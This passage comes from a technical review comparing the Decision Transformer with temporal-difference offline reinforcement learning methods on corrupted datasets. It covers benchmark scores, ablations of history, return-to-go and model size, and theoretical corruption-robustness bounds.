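At the start, the gap is about five times the noise, so the two episodes are easy to tell apart. Ten steps from the end, the noise is twice the gap. The return-to-go remains useful for most of a long episode with steady rewards, but it is much less useful in short episodes or when rewards are rare.

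TD learning has to compare actions in the same state, and one action usually changes the return only slightly. Suppose two actions lead to the same next state but one earns 1 more. Random corruption reduces the expected gap to 0.7, while each target has noise of 9.5. The learner needs nearly 1,500 examples of each action for the estimated gap to be twice its standard error. The reduced halfcheetah dataset has 20,000 transitions in all, spread over many states. The network can pool similar states, but it has to preserve the differences between actions.

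In *TD or not TD*, Amiranashvili, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2018) found that value learning performed worse when targets summed rewards over too many steps. They thought the likely cause was noise, because choosing an action depends on "fine differences" between action values. However, a method that summed at most 32 real rewards and used no bootstrapping handled noisy rewards better than TD learning did. When they replaced a simple reward for collecting health kits in a video game with the noisier change in health, this method's score stayed within 1%, while the TD methods lost considerably more. The agents learned by playing, and the noise was part of the game rather than a recording error, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about corrupted datasets.

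This doesn't prove that TD learning must do worse than a DT. The comparison favours a DT partly because its task is easier. It learns what happened in high-return episodes, including the bad actions, without working out which actions earned the return. TD learning also benefits more from averaging as the data grow. Random reward errors enter its targets and have a mean of zero, so ten times as much data cuts the noise in an estimate by a factor of about three. In a DT the same errors are in the inputs, where more examples don't remove them, and the model only learns more precisely which actions go with noisy returns. Consistent with this, RIQL scored higher than DT under random reward errors when Xu and colleagues used the full MuJoCo datasets.

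If the return-to-go no longer helps to predict actions, training gives it little weight, and a DT falls back on imitating the recorded behaviour from states and past actions. A TD method that simply picks the highest-valued action cannot fall back on imitation. Yang and colleagues tested a version of IQL that learned values in the same way but trained the policy to maximise $Q$ instead of imitating the data. With 10% of each element corrupted, its score on hopper and walker2d fell almost to zero, well below behaviour cloning. Part of IQL's tolerance therefore comes from imitation, which it shares with DT.

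### Flipped rewards change the scale

At the usual settings, adversarial corruption flips the sign of 30% of rewards, which cuts the average reward and the expected return to 0.4 times their true values. An episode that earned 4,000 then has a recorded return of about 1,600, and one that earned 1,000 has about 400. The recorded return varies with the number of rewards that happen to be flipped. For an episode of 1,000 steps that each earn 4, the standard deviation of the recorded return is about 116, which is too small to confuse these two episodes.

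Corruption is more likely to change the order of returns when each return depends on only a few rewards. If success earns a single reward of 1 and failure earns nothing, the reward for each success has a 30% chance of becoming −1, which ranks that success below failure.

Even if the order stays the same, the scale on which a user chooses a target return has changed. At test time, the program subtracts true rewards from the target, but the model learned from returns-to-go that fell at 40% of the true rate. The next table shows this for a robot that earns a reward of 4 per step.

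| Steps completed | Average return-to-go in the corrupted data | Target that starts at 1,600 | Target that starts at 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 4,000 |
| 400 | 960 | 0 | 2,400 |
| 1,000 | 0 | −2,400 | 0 |

A target return of 4,000 is right for the real task but is two and a half times the typical return of the best recorded episodes. A target of 1,600 matches the data at first, but subtracting the full reward at each step lowers it too quickly, and it ends far below zero. To keep the target consistent with the data, the user would have to start at 1,600 and multiply each reward by 0.4 before subtracting it, which requires knowing how the data were corrupted. Random corruption causes a milder mismatch, with a factor of 0.7.

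*Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a target return set too high can produce poor or unsafe behaviour. However, a mismatched target doesn't seem to have done much damage in the benchmark, since DT's average score was higher with flipped rewards than with random ones.

TD learning needs no target return from the user, and multiplying every value by 0.4 leaves the best action unchanged. On walker2d, EDAC scored 57.3 with flipped rewards and 4.3 with random ones, which suggests that scatter in the rewards does more harm than the change of scale. IQL is somewhat sensitive to scale because it weights each recorded action by $e^{\beta(Q-V)}$. With $\beta = 3$, as Yang and colleagues set it, an action whose $Q$ exceeds $V$ by 1 gets a weight of about 20. After the rescaling, the difference is 0.4 and the weight is about 3.3, so IQL favours the better actions less strongly and behaves more like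 plain behaviour cloning.

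## Decision Transformer and temporal-difference methods compared under random corruption

In their main experiment, Xu and colleagues trained DT and competing methods on the nine small datasets described earlier. They corrupted the states, actions or rewards at the usual rate and scale, which gives 27 combinations of dataset and corrupted element. Three of the competing methods, CQL, RIQL and UWMSG, use TD learning. UWMSG, which was designed for corrupted rewards and next states, trains several value networks and gives less weight to transitions whose values are uncertain.

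DT averaged 45.1 over the 27 combinations, compared with 31.1 for BC, 29.3 for RIQL, 3.8 for CQL and 3.5 for UWMSG. RDT, the version of DT with added defences, averaged 57.8. DT scored 46.0 with corrupted states, 38.5 with corrupted actions and 50.9 with corrupted rewards, while RIQL scored 25.4, 28.0 and 34.7 respectively. DT beat RIQL in 20 of the 27 combinations. Although RIQL was designed to withstand these three types of corruption, on average it did slightly worse than BC, which is plain imitation.

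The lead is very uneven across tasks. The next table averages the published scores over the three kinds of corruption.

| Datasets | DT | RIQL | BC | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo, 10% of the data | 21.2 | 13.7 | 9.1 | 7.9 |
| Kitchen | 33.6 | 35.4 | 25.3 | 3.6 |
| Adroit, 1% of the data | 80.6 | 38.9 | 58.9 | −0.1 |

RIQL did slightly better than DT on Kitchen, and about 88% of DT's overall lead over RIQL comes from the three Adroit datasets. Those datasets are expert recordings, so a method can do well just by copying the expert. BC beat RIQL on them by 20 points. The Adroit scores may therefore depend more on how well a method imitates an expert from a few demonstrations than on how well it copes with errors.

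DT also scored lower than CQL on the reduced halfcheetah data under all three corruptions. CQL scored 9.7 to DT's 6.3 with corrupted states, 19.8 to 3.6 with corrupted actions, and 30.4 to 9.3 with corrupted rewards. CQL was among the best methods on this dataset, but its overall average was 3.8 because it performed close to a random policy on most of the others.

### The effect of dataset size

Xu and colleagues repeated the test on the full MuJoCo datasets. DT averaged 48.9 and RIQL 47.0. Judging by the spread across seeds, that gap is about one standard error, so the two methods effectively tied. UWMSG rose to 35.6 and CQL to 31.0, both above BC's 26.6.

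These averages aren't directly comparable with the 45.1 and 29.3 from the main experiment, because those also include Kitchen and Adroit. On the same three MuJoCo tasks, DT led RIQL by 7.5 points with 10% of the data and by 1.9 with all of it. The table splits the scores by corrupted element and includes results from an earlier test by Yang and colleagues on the same full datasets. Each cell gives DT's score first and RIQL's second.

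| Test | States | Actions | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, 10% of the data | 20.1 / 9.7 | 19.3 / 12.8 | 24.2 / 18.6 |
| 2024, all the data | 42.1 / 22.7 | 52.4 / 57.8 | 52.3 / 60.4 |
| 2023, all the data | 51.1 / 39.4 | 20.7 / 72.7 | 60.9 / 70.5 |

With more data, RIQL overtook DT when actions or rewards were corrupted, but not when states were. This fits the argument that random reward errors average out of TD targets as the data grow, while a wrong state damages two transitions. The two methods ranked in the same order in every column of both full-data tests, even though the 2023 test made state corruption easier for RIQL by leaving the next states intact.

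The sizes of the gaps are much less certain. RIQL scored 72.7 under action corruption in the 2023 paper and 57.8 in the 2024 one, although the noise formula, rate and scale were the same. Xu and colleagues concluded from RIQL's learning curve that it may need longer training on the full datasets. They trained it for 1 million steps, whereas Yang and colleagues used 3 million and also tuned RIQL's settings for each dataset and type of corruption. Xu and colleagues found 1 million steps to be enough with 10% of the data, so the concern about training length applies to the full-data results and not to the main experiment.

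Longer training would make RIQL's training time an issue. On walker2d, using one GPU, DT took 1.22 hours to train for 100,000 steps, and RIQL took 4.14 hours for 1 million. At the same speed, RIQL would take about 12 hours for 3 million steps.

DT's scores changed even more between the two papers. Under action corruption it averaged 20.7 in 2023 and 52.4 in 2024. Its halfcheetah score hardly changed, but its hopper score rose from 15.5 to 63.2 and its walker2d score from 10.3 to 59.0. Xu and colleagues discuss the fall in RIQL's scores but not this rise in DT's, and the two descriptions of the corruption don't explain it. The 32-point difference is larger than most of the gaps between methods in these experiments. It also helps explain why the earlier paper reached the opposite conclusion, with RIQL scoring 60.0 and DT 46.0 over four corrupted elements, including next states.

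Xu and colleagues also tested intermediate dataset sizes, using 20% and 50% of the MuJoCo data and 5% and 10% of the Adroit data. Every method improved with more data. RIQL performed about as well as DT on the larger datasets but worse on the smaller ones.

A small dataset alone doesn't guarantee DT an advantage. Xu and colleagues also sampled 2% of two other sets of MuJoCo recordings, one from a moderately skilled policy and one from an expert. Each sample has about 20,000 transitions, the same as the reduced halfcheetah data. On the moderately skilled recordings, RIQL averaged 35.1 and DT 34.8, and their scores were close whichever element was corrupted. On the expert recordings, DT averaged 32.3 and RIQL 27.6, but RIQL did slightly better with corrupted rewards, largely because it scored 89.5 on hopper, compared with DT's 49.5.

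Two more datasets, also cut to about 20,000 transitions, came from NeoRL, a benchmark meant to be closer to practical use. In one, the task is to control energy storage to smooth electricity demand, and DT earned about 25% more reward than RIQL. In the other, a trading simulator, DT did better with corrupted states, and RIQL did better with corrupted actions and rewards. The full MuJoCo data showed the same split, though it is far larger. The kind of data therefore matters as well as the amount, and DT's most consistent advantage is under state corruption.

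### Low scores and large drops

All the scores so far come from training on corrupted data. A low score shows fragility only if the method would have done better on clean data. Someone choosing a method for a damaged dataset may care only about the final score, but whether DT is robust depends on how much its score drops when the training data is corrupted.

Average score and percentage lost to corruption can rank methods in opposite orders. Yang and colleagues compared scores under random corruption with scores on clean data and found that BC lost 0.4% on average, RIQL 17.0%, IQL 31.2% and CQL 42.3%. BC lost the least but averaged only 23.7, while RIQL averaged 60.0. BC also had an advantage, since two of the four corruptions didn't change its training data. The comparison of losses didn't include DT.

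For their experiment with random actions, Houssaini and colleagues chose tasks that every method can learn from clean data, so that weak clean performance would not be mistaken for a lack of robustness. CQL's results show that the nine small datasets don't meet that standard.

BC ignores rewards, so its average of 38.9 under reward corruption in the main experiment is also its clean score. (It scored the same on all nine datasets when the rewards were flipped instead.) Its average fell to about 27, a loss of roughly 30%, when states or actions were corrupted. DT averaged 46.0 with 30% of the states corrupted, which is higher than BC's clean score. RIQL stayed below BC's clean score under all three types of corruption.

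DT and the TD methods have no such built-in baseline, but later work provides an approximate one. In *ADG*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained several methods on clean MuJoCo data, on data with corrupted states, and on data that a diffusion model had repaired. They plotted the clean averages but did not tabulate them. They reported that repair brought performance close to the clean level, so their tabulated scores on repaired data can substitute for clean scores. The substitute is imperfect because repair leaves some errors and may suit some methods better than others, and the comparison with clean data covers only MuJoCo.

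The next table gives the average score on repaired data, then the score on data with corrupted states, and the share lost.

| Datasets | DT | RIQL |
|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo, all the data | 58.0 to 42.1 (27%) | 44.5 to 22.7 (49%) |
| MuJoCo, 10% of the data | 32.6 to 20.1 (38%) | 11.4 to 9.7 (15%) |
| Kitchen | 47.3 to 33.3 (30%) | 40.4 to 28.3 (30%) |
| Adroit, 1% of the data | 95.4 to 84.7 (11%) | 64.6 to 38.1 (41%) |

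DT lost a smaller share of its score than RIQL on the full MuJoCo data and on Adroit, and about the same share on Kitchen. It lost a larger share on the reduced MuJoCo data, although Xu and colleagues single out that setting as the one where DT is especially robust. RIQL's score there had little room to fall, since it reached only 11.4 even after repair. Those datasets seem to contain too little data for RIQL to learn from, with or without errors.

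Across the nine small datasets, DT led RIQL by 20.6 points when states were corrupted and by 19.7 after the data were repaired. If repaired data are a fair substitute for clean data, almost all of DT's lead would exist without any corruption. DT learns better than RIQL on these small datasets and keeps its lead when the states are noisy, which is useful but doesn't show that it is unusually resistant to errors. There are no comparable figures for actions or rewards corrupted separately.

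CQL's near-zero scores have even less to do with corruption. After repair, CQL still averaged only 4.1 on the nine small datasets and stayed at about zero on Adroit. On the full MuJoCo data, where CQL can learn the tasks, its score fell 25%, from 49.6 to 37.1. DT lost about the same share, although CQL has no special defence against errors.

Halfcheetah is the clearest case of real fragility in DT. With 10% of the data, DT scored 26.4 after repair and 6.3 with corrupted states, a loss of about three quarters, while CQL fell from 17.3 to 11.0. DT could evidently learn a fair amount from the dataset's 20 trajectories after repair, so poor learning doesn't explain why CQL beat it under state corruption.

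Weak performance on clean data can also count against DT. Yang and colleagues tested four AntMaze datasets, in which a simulated four-legged robot must navigate a maze and earns a reward only at the goal. They corrupted 20% of the entries, using smaller errors for states. DT scored 0.0 in all 16 combinations of dataset and corrupted element, while RIQL averaged 34.5, IQL 19.4 and CQL 5.2. BC also scored 0.0 throughout, even where the corruption didn't affect its training data. These mazes require stitching, and Kostrikov and colleagues had found that imitation methods do this very poorly even on clean data. DT's zeros are therefore weak evidence of fragility, though RIQL is still the better choice for a corrupted maze dataset.

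### Repetitions of the comparison

Under random state corruption, the *ADG* paper reports average scores over twelve datasets of 45.0 for DT and 24.7 for RIQL. These figures agree with the main result but don't replicate it, because they are evidently reused from Xu and colleagues. Both methods' scores and their spread across seeds are the same in the two papers on all twelve datasets. Jiawei Xu, Rui Yang and Baoxiang Wang are also authors of both papers.

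Liu and colleagues also tested plain IQL, which the main experiment had left out. It averaged 24.9, almost the same as RIQL. Their CQL scores differ from the earlier ones, averaging 37.1 instead of 30.6 on the full MuJoCo data.

Another test added normally distributed noise to the states, with three times the variance of the usual uniform noise. Over the six full and reduced MuJoCo datasets, DT averaged 34.6 and IQL 20.5. These new runs support DT's advantage over a standard TD method under state corruption. However, DT had averaged only 31.1 on the same datasets with the weaker uniform noise, so differences of a few points between experiments probably mean little.

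In another new test, Liu and colleagues corrupted the state, action and reward together in a random 30% of steps. DT averaged 32.7 over the twelve datasets, RIQL 22.9, IQL 19.0 and CQL 0.9. DT led RIQL by a wide margin on MuJoCo and Kitchen but trailed it on Adroit, by 32.0 to 55.2. In the main experiment, by contrast, most of DT's lead came from Adroit.

Some of these scores are hard to reconcile with the reused ones. When corruption went from states only to all three elements, RIQL's score rose from 39.0 to 64.3 on the door task, and DT's rose from 37.0 to 51.3 on kitchen-complete. Further damage to the data shouldn't help either method, so the new runs may have differed from the old ones in some other way, or results may vary more than four seeds can show. Either way, the exact size of DT's lead on any one group of tasks is unreliable.

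A brief search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no independent replication of the comparison. Later papers on corrupted data do refer to it. For example, *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) discusses RDT as an existing approach.

Other papers compare DT with alternative methods more generally. *A Comparison Between Decision Transformers and Traditional Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) compares it with CQL and IQL on continuous control tasks. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) discusses an earlier comparison with BC and CQL on D4RL and on Robomimic, a collection of robot manipulation data, with both frequent and rare rewards. Such studies could supply the clean-data baselines that the corruption experiments lack, provided they used the same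 small datasets and training settings.

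## Which part of the Decision Transformer makes it tolerant

Xu and colleagues attribute DT's resilience to its supervised training and to its treatment of control as a sequence problem. After varying the model's settings, they also credit its capacity, the length of its history and the return-to-go. Their explanation comes down to four premises:

- Supervised training never builds a target from the model's own estimates, so errors can't spread through bootstrapping.
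- The model reads up to 20 steps at once, so correct entries can make up for a wrong one.
- The return-to-go picks out good behaviour without a learned value function.
- A larger model copes better than a smaller one.

All four could be true without explaining tolerance. A feature that adds ten points on both clean and corrupted data makes DT a better learner but not a more tolerant one. Xu and colleagues ran ablations on history, returns and model size, removing or varying one feature at a time. They discuss which settings scored higher, but not how much each version lost compared with clean data. They plotted the results without tabulating them, so the ablations show the direction of each effect but not its size.

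### Supervised training

Behaviour cloning (BC) is a useful control because it shares DT's supervised training but takes neither history nor returns as input. In the main experiment it averaged about 2 points more than RIQL and 14 fewer than DT. Avoiding bootstrapping was therefore enough to match a TD method built to resist corruption, but most of DT's lead must come from something else. BC also used a different architecture, a plain feed-forward network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), so the 14-point gap can't be attributed to history or returns alone.

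Supervised training does not protect a model from wrong labels. BC averaged 38.9 on the nine small datasets with clean states and actions, but only 6.3 after Xu and colleagues replaced 30% of the actions with low-value ones. On the same corrupted data, DT averaged 22.1 and RIQL 19.2, so RIQL did much better than BC even though RIQL bootstraps and BC doesn't. Most of RIQL's advantage over BC came from Adroit, where RIQL scored 42.4 and BC 8.4.

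In another experiment, Xu and colleagues used DT's transformer in the policy networks of RIQL and UWMSG but left the value networks unchanged, so both methods still learned their values by bootstrapping from corrupted data. RIQL improved considerably, most of all on Adroit, which suggests that bad values were not its whole problem. UWMSG did not improve, which Xu and colleagues attributed to the difficulty of learning $Q$ values.

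The difference may come from how each method trains its policy. RIQL's policy is trained to imitate recorded actions, so it benefits from a network that imitates well, especially on expert recordings. UWMSG's policy is trained to maximise the learned values, and a better network can't help much if those values are wrong. Part of RIQL's weakness on small datasets therefore seems to come from its policy network rather than from bootstrapping. Xu and colleagues conclude that a transformer does not make either method outperform RDT, but they don't discuss whether it makes RIQL perform as well as a plain DT.

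### History

History could help the policy in the earlier example, which was fitted to one noisy sensor reading. Suppose the model also has the previous reading, and the true value has hardly changed. Averaging the two readings halves the noise variance, which raises the fitted response from 1/1.1 (91%) of the right strength to 1/1.05 (95%). Ten such readings would raise it to 99%. Older readings are less useful when the robot is moving, but past actions also help, because in a deterministic simulator the previous state and action determine the current state.

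In the ablation, Kitchen scores rose with longer history and depended little on the return-to-go. MuJoCo scores showed the reverse pattern. Xu and colleagues suggest that Kitchen's rare rewards make the return-to-go uninformative, so the model has to rely on the history.

History could also help on Kitchen for a reason unrelated to errors in the data. The data come from people, whose behaviour may depend on more than the current state, as Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023) point out in *When Should We Prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* A person who has just opened the microwave may already have decided what to do next, and the recent past would help a model predict that choice.

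The table shows how far each method's scores fell from its clean baseline, which is a better test. As before, BC's scores under reward corruption serve as its clean scores, and DT's scores on repaired data stand in for clean ones.

| Datasets | BC, clean | BC, wrong states | BC, wrong actions | DT, repaired | DT, wrong states | DT, wrong actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo, 10% of the data | 10.6 | 8.6 (−19%) | 8.1 (−24%) | 32.6 | 20.1 (−38%) | 19.3 (−41%) |
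| Kitchen | 36.3 | 16.8 (−54%) | 22.8 (−37%) | 47.3 | 33.3 (−30%) | 23.1 (−51%) |
| Adroit, 1% of the data | 69.7 | 57.8 (−17%) | 49.1 (−30%) | 95.4 | 84.7 (−11%) | 73.2 (−23%) |

With wrong states in Kitchen, BC lost more than half its score and DT lost 30%. Kitchen is also where longer history helped in the ablation, so this result is the best evidence that history makes up for wrong states. On MuJoCo, DT lost a larger share than BC, although BC's score was already low. On Adroit, DT led BC by about 26 points without corruption and 27 with wrong states, so its lead there doesn't come mainly from tolerating errors.

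Wrong actions, however, cut DT's score in Kitchen by about half, a larger share than BC lost. A wrong action is a wrong label, which context cannot correct during ordinary training.

Relying on history can also hurt DT at test time, because it learns from recorded histories but then acts on a history that its own actions have produced. Gautam, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Guided Decision Transformer*, measured how far the two diverge. They trained a separate network to predict the next state, froze it, and ran a DT in a simulated maze. They averaged the network's recent prediction errors and set a threshold at the 95th percentile of those averages on held-out recordings. During the DT's runs, the average rose above the threshold and stayed there for long stretches, which suggests that the histories no longer resembled the training data.

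Their remedy varies how much history the model uses. At each step, the model proposes actions from the last 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps. The method discards any history length whose recent error is above the threshold, then uses a learned value function to choose among the remaining actions. Compared with choosing by value alone, this cut the longest stretch of high error to about an eighth of its length and improved the score. Cutting the history to one step whenever the error rose too high worked less well, so the longer histories were useful while they stayed familiar.

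Gautam and colleagues trained on clean data, and corruption could make the mismatch between training and evaluation histories better or worse. At the usual corruption rate, almost every training window contains wrong states, but the simulator used for scoring supplies only correct ones. A DT trained on corrupted states therefore receives unfamiliar histories from the start of evaluation. These cleaner inputs may do no harm, but a policy that learned worse actions from bad data may also drift into unfamiliar states sooner.

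### The return-to-go

Removing the return-to-go lowered performance more on MuJoCo than on Kitchen. The MuJoCo recordings range from a robot's first attempts to moderate skill, so the return helps distinguish better recordings from worse ones. On Adroit, every recording comes from an expert policy, so quality varies much less. DT's 26-point lead over BC on Adroit probably comes from the transformer or the history.

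Clean robot data support the same distinction. Bhargava and colleagues gave their DT a history of only one step on Robomimic, so it differed from BC mainly in its return-to-go and architecture. On machine-generated recordings of mixed quality, DT succeeded in 89.6% of attempts with frequent rewards and 88.2% with rare ones, while BC succeeded in 57.2%. On demonstrations by one experienced person, BC succeeded in 91.3% of attempts and DT in 83.1%. Conditioning on returns seems to help when the data mix good and bad behaviour.

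DT reads a return-to-go at every step in its window, and most of them may be unnecessary. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, start from the identity

$$R_{t-1} = r_{t-1} + R_t.$$

A window of returns-to-go contains the same information as the latest return-to-go plus the past rewards. If the past rewards add no information about the current situation beyond what is in the states and actions, the earlier returns-to-go are redundant.

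On nine clean MuJoCo datasets, an ordinary DT averaged 75.0, and a DT that could attend only to the latest return-to-go averaged 75.3. A redesigned model averaged 82.6. It leaves returns out of the transformer's input and uses the latest one to adjust the output just before the action is predicted. The redundant earlier returns therefore barely affected the score, and most of the gain came from the new way of using the return. One dataset, hopper-medium, accounted for nearly half of the gain, with its score rising from 68.3 to 99.4.

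The identity also shows that DT can't use history to correct a wrong return-to-go. An error in a future reward shifts every return-to-go in the window by the same amount, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. Earlier returns-to-go only add any errors in past rewards, so dropping them might make DT more tolerant of reward corruption.

However, the argument for redundancy may fail when states are corrupted. A running robot's reward depends on its forward speed, so a correct past reward is evidence about the speed even when the recorded state is wrong. Wang and colleagues accept that past rewards can help when similar-looking states have very different rewards. They didn't train on corrupted data, so neither effect has been measured.

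### Model size

Adding transformer blocks raised DT's scores on MuJoCo and Kitchen, with the history fixed at 20 steps. Xu and colleagues credit this partly to the larger model's greater capability.

Larger models do not always do better. Bhargava and colleagues varied DT from 6 to 64 layers on four Atari games and found that extra parameters made little difference or even hurt, while five times as much data raised the average score by a factor of two and a half. Xu and colleagues use only three blocks by default, so the two experiments may cover different ranges, with size helping small models but no longer helping by six layers.

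A transformer is not always necessary either. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) got similar results when they replaced the transformer in their outcome-conditioned method with an MLP with three hidden layers. None of these experiments shows that a larger model loses less performance when the data is corrupted. A larger model could even do worse when labels are wrong, because it can fit individual errors more closely.

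### The dispute over when to use a Decision Transformer

Two studies on clean data reach different conclusions about whether DT is worth using. Bhargava and colleagues compared it with CQL and BC on nine D4RL locomotion datasets and two Robomimic tasks, lifting a cube and moving a can. They also made a sparse version of the D4RL data by moving each episode's whole return to its last step.

In *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Omori, Dong and Ross repeated the sparse-reward comparisons and added an MLP version of the filtered behaviour cloning that Chen and colleagues had compared with DT. Where the reward is only success or failure, they kept the successful trajectories instead of the top 10%. Robomimic scores in the table are success rates in percent.

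| Test | DT | CQL | BC | Filtered BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL, frequent rewards (Bhargava and colleagues) | 77.5 | 83.6 | 38.7 | not tested |
| D4RL, sparse rewards (Bhargava and colleagues) | 76.6 | 40.8 | 38.7 | not tested |
| D4RL, sparse rewards (Omori and colleagues) | 75.4 | 40.8 | 38.7 | 78.2 |
| Robomimic, sparse rewards (Bhargava and colleagues) | 88 | 30 | 57 | not tested |
| Robomimic, sparse rewards (Omori and colleagues) | 86 | 30 | 45 | 89 |

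Moving the rewards to the end of each trajectory halved CQL's score on D4RL but barely changed DT's. Bhargava and colleagues suggest this is because CQL has to carry the final reward back through many TD updates, whereas DT is given the return at every step.

Bhargava and colleagues also found that DT needed more data than CQL. When they trained on only the highest-return trajectories, CQL reached its best score with about 5% of the dataset, while DT needed about 20%. This seems to conflict with DT's advantage on Xu and colleagues' small datasets, but the way the data were selected may explain the difference, since a random 10% includes many poor episodes and the best 5% contains only good ones. Bhargava and colleagues think CQL does well on the best trajectories because the recorded behaviour is already close to optimal. Adding poorer trajectories sometimes made CQL perform worse but never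 did so for DT.

Two of their other experiments aren't corruption tests, though they sound like them. In one, they doubled each dataset by adding data with random actions. Some of the added data came from a random policy, and the rest came from a trained DT that acted for several steps before taking one random action. The robot did take those actions, so the data accurately records bad behaviour. DT's and CQL's scores fell by less than 10% on average, and BC's fell by more. CQL's results were erratic, with its score falling to almost nothing on one Robomimic task and almost doubling on another.

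In the other, they added noise to the actions of already trained policies. With noise on a quarter of steps and good training data, all the methods lost similar amounts of performance. With larger noise on half the steps and poorer data, CQL held up best. The training data stayed clean, so this tests how well policies perform in an unpredictable environment.

The sparse version of D4RL is closer to corrupted data. Its records are correct if the delayed reward is the task's real reward, but if the original rewards are the true ones, almost every reward entry is wrong and only each episode's total is exact. In that case, DT tolerates errors in reward timing very well, but the test includes no errors in an episode's total reward.

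Omori and colleagues argue that with sparse rewards, the return-to-go does little more than mark which trajectories are good, so a DT should learn much the same policy as filtered cloning. Consistent with this, filtered cloning beat DT on seven of the nine D4RL datasets, with about half the parameters and a third of the training time. Its lead is small, at 2.8 points, while the spread across seeds is about 6 for each method. Almost all of the lead comes from the medium-replay data, where filtered cloning scored 69.4 and DT 58.8. When they trained DT on the filtered data, its D4RL average fell to 72.9, which suggests that it had been learning something from the poorer trajectories.

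They did not test corrupted data either. Filtering should still work despite random reward errors in long episodes, because returns usually stay in the right order. It would not help with wrong states and actions, which would be just as common in the trajectories it keeps. It would also leave very little training data in the small datasets, since ten percent of the reduced halfcheetah data is two trajectories. Chen and colleagues found that DT did far better than filtered cloning with scarce data on Breakout, which suggests that DT would keep its advantage on these small datasets.

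### When returns depend on luck

Conditioning on returns has a weakness that TD learning avoids. A DT learns which actions came before a given return, and that is a different question from which actions cause it. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write the policy that such a model would learn from unlimited data as

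$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the behaviour policy and $g$ is the target return. The model starts from the recorded behaviour and favours actions that were more often followed by a return of exactly $g$.

In the game that Tang and colleagues describe, for example, a model given a target of 15 always chooses the risky opening, because no other action ever earned 15.

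A target of 8 would fix that case, but in other cases no choice of target helps. Suppose a good action succeeds 90% of the time but appears in only 10% of the records, while a bad action succeeds 10% of the time and appears in the other 90%. Each action then accounts for half of the recorded successes. A model given success as its target therefore picks each action half the time and succeeds 50% of the time, when always picking the good action would succeed 90% of the time.

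Paster and colleagues built a similar gambling task and a version of Connect Four in which the opponent plays perfectly, except for a small chance of failing to block the rightmost column. The agent can guarantee a win by playing well to the end, or it can try to stack four pieces in that column, which works only if the opponent fails to block it. The quick wins from stacking are recorded accurately, but they are a poor guide to how to play.

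Brandfonbrener and colleagues also proved when return conditioning does work. Their theorem makes three assumptions. At least a share $\alpha$ of recorded episodes from each starting state must reach the target return. The reward or next state may differ from a fixed, predictable outcome with probability at most $\epsilon$. The target must fall by each reward received, as it does in a DT. With rewards between 0 and 1 and episodes of $H$ steps, the policy then falls short of its target by at most

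$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2.$$

If episodes last 100 steps, 10% of them reach the target return, and an unpredictable outcome occurs once in 10,000 steps, the shortfall is at most 0.0001 × 12 × 100² = 12, out of a possible return of 100. With 1,000 steps, the shortfall could be 1,200, which is more than the highest possible return, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything.

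The theorem assumes accurate records, but one could try to extend it by treating corrupted rewards as random outputs of the environment. At a corruption rate of 30%, $\epsilon$ would be about 0.3, and the bound would exceed the highest possible return for any episode of two steps or more. DT does much better than this in practice because many independent errors partly cancel in a long return, while the bound must also cover cases where a single unlucky outcome determines the result.

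Even a fully predictable environment can be hard for return conditioning. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct one where the amount of data needed grows with the number of steps $H$ as $10^{H/2}$, which is ten billion for 20 steps. The model learns the right first move only from episodes with exceptionally high returns, which the recorded policy almost never produces. TD learning also needs each useful transition to appear in the data, but the transitions can come from different episodes. They also find in their analysis that return conditioning learns at a similar rate to cloning the top few percent of trajectories, which agrees with Omori and colleagues' experiments.

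### What theory guarantees for corrupted data

The guarantees for corrupted data cover methods that learn values. Most of these guarantees assume a linear Markov decision process, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of $d$ features of the state and action. The guarantees bound the gap between the learned policy's return and the best policy's. With average rewards between 0 and 1 and episodes of $H$ steps, this gap can never exceed $H$, so a bound above $H$ is uninformative.

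*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) considers an attacker who can inspect the data and replace a share $\epsilon$ of the transitions with anything. It proves that a gap of order $dH\epsilon$ is then unavoidable in the worst case, even if the attacker changes only rewards and the dataset is unlimited.

The proof uses the fact that with 100 combinations of state and action, the rarest makes up at most 1% of the data. An attacker who controls 1% can therefore rewrite every reward recorded for that combination, and no learner can tell whether the action is good or the records are false. At the usual corruption rate of 30%, four combinations are enough, because the rarest makes up at most 25% of the data. The proof doesn't depend on how the learner works, so it applies to a DT as well as to TD learning.

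The positive results depend on the data's coverage. Full coverage requires the data to vary by at least $\xi$ in every direction of the feature space. A weaker condition requires good coverage only of what the best policy does, and $\kappa$ measures how far the data fall short of that.

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses the weaker kind of condition and measures corruption by its total amount $\zeta$ over $n$ episodes. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026) studies problems with more features than trajectories, where only $s$ of the features matter. The attacker can rewrite a fraction $\epsilon$ of the trajectories in full.

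The table gives the part of each bound due to corruption, leaving out constants and logarithms. In the second row, $\sigma$ is the noise in the rewards.

| Result | Coverage | Gap due to corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, lower bound | any | $dH\epsilon$ |
| Zhang and colleagues | full | $(\sigma + H)H^2\epsilon/\xi$ |
| Ye and colleagues, linear case | best policy | $\zeta d/n$ |
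| Tran and colleagues | full | $H^3 s\sqrt{\epsilon}/\xi$ |
| Tran and colleagues, slow estimator | best policy | $H^3\sqrt{\kappa s \epsilon}$ |
| Tran and colleagues, fast estimator | best policy | $H^3\sqrt{\kappa s}\,\epsilon^{1/4}$ |

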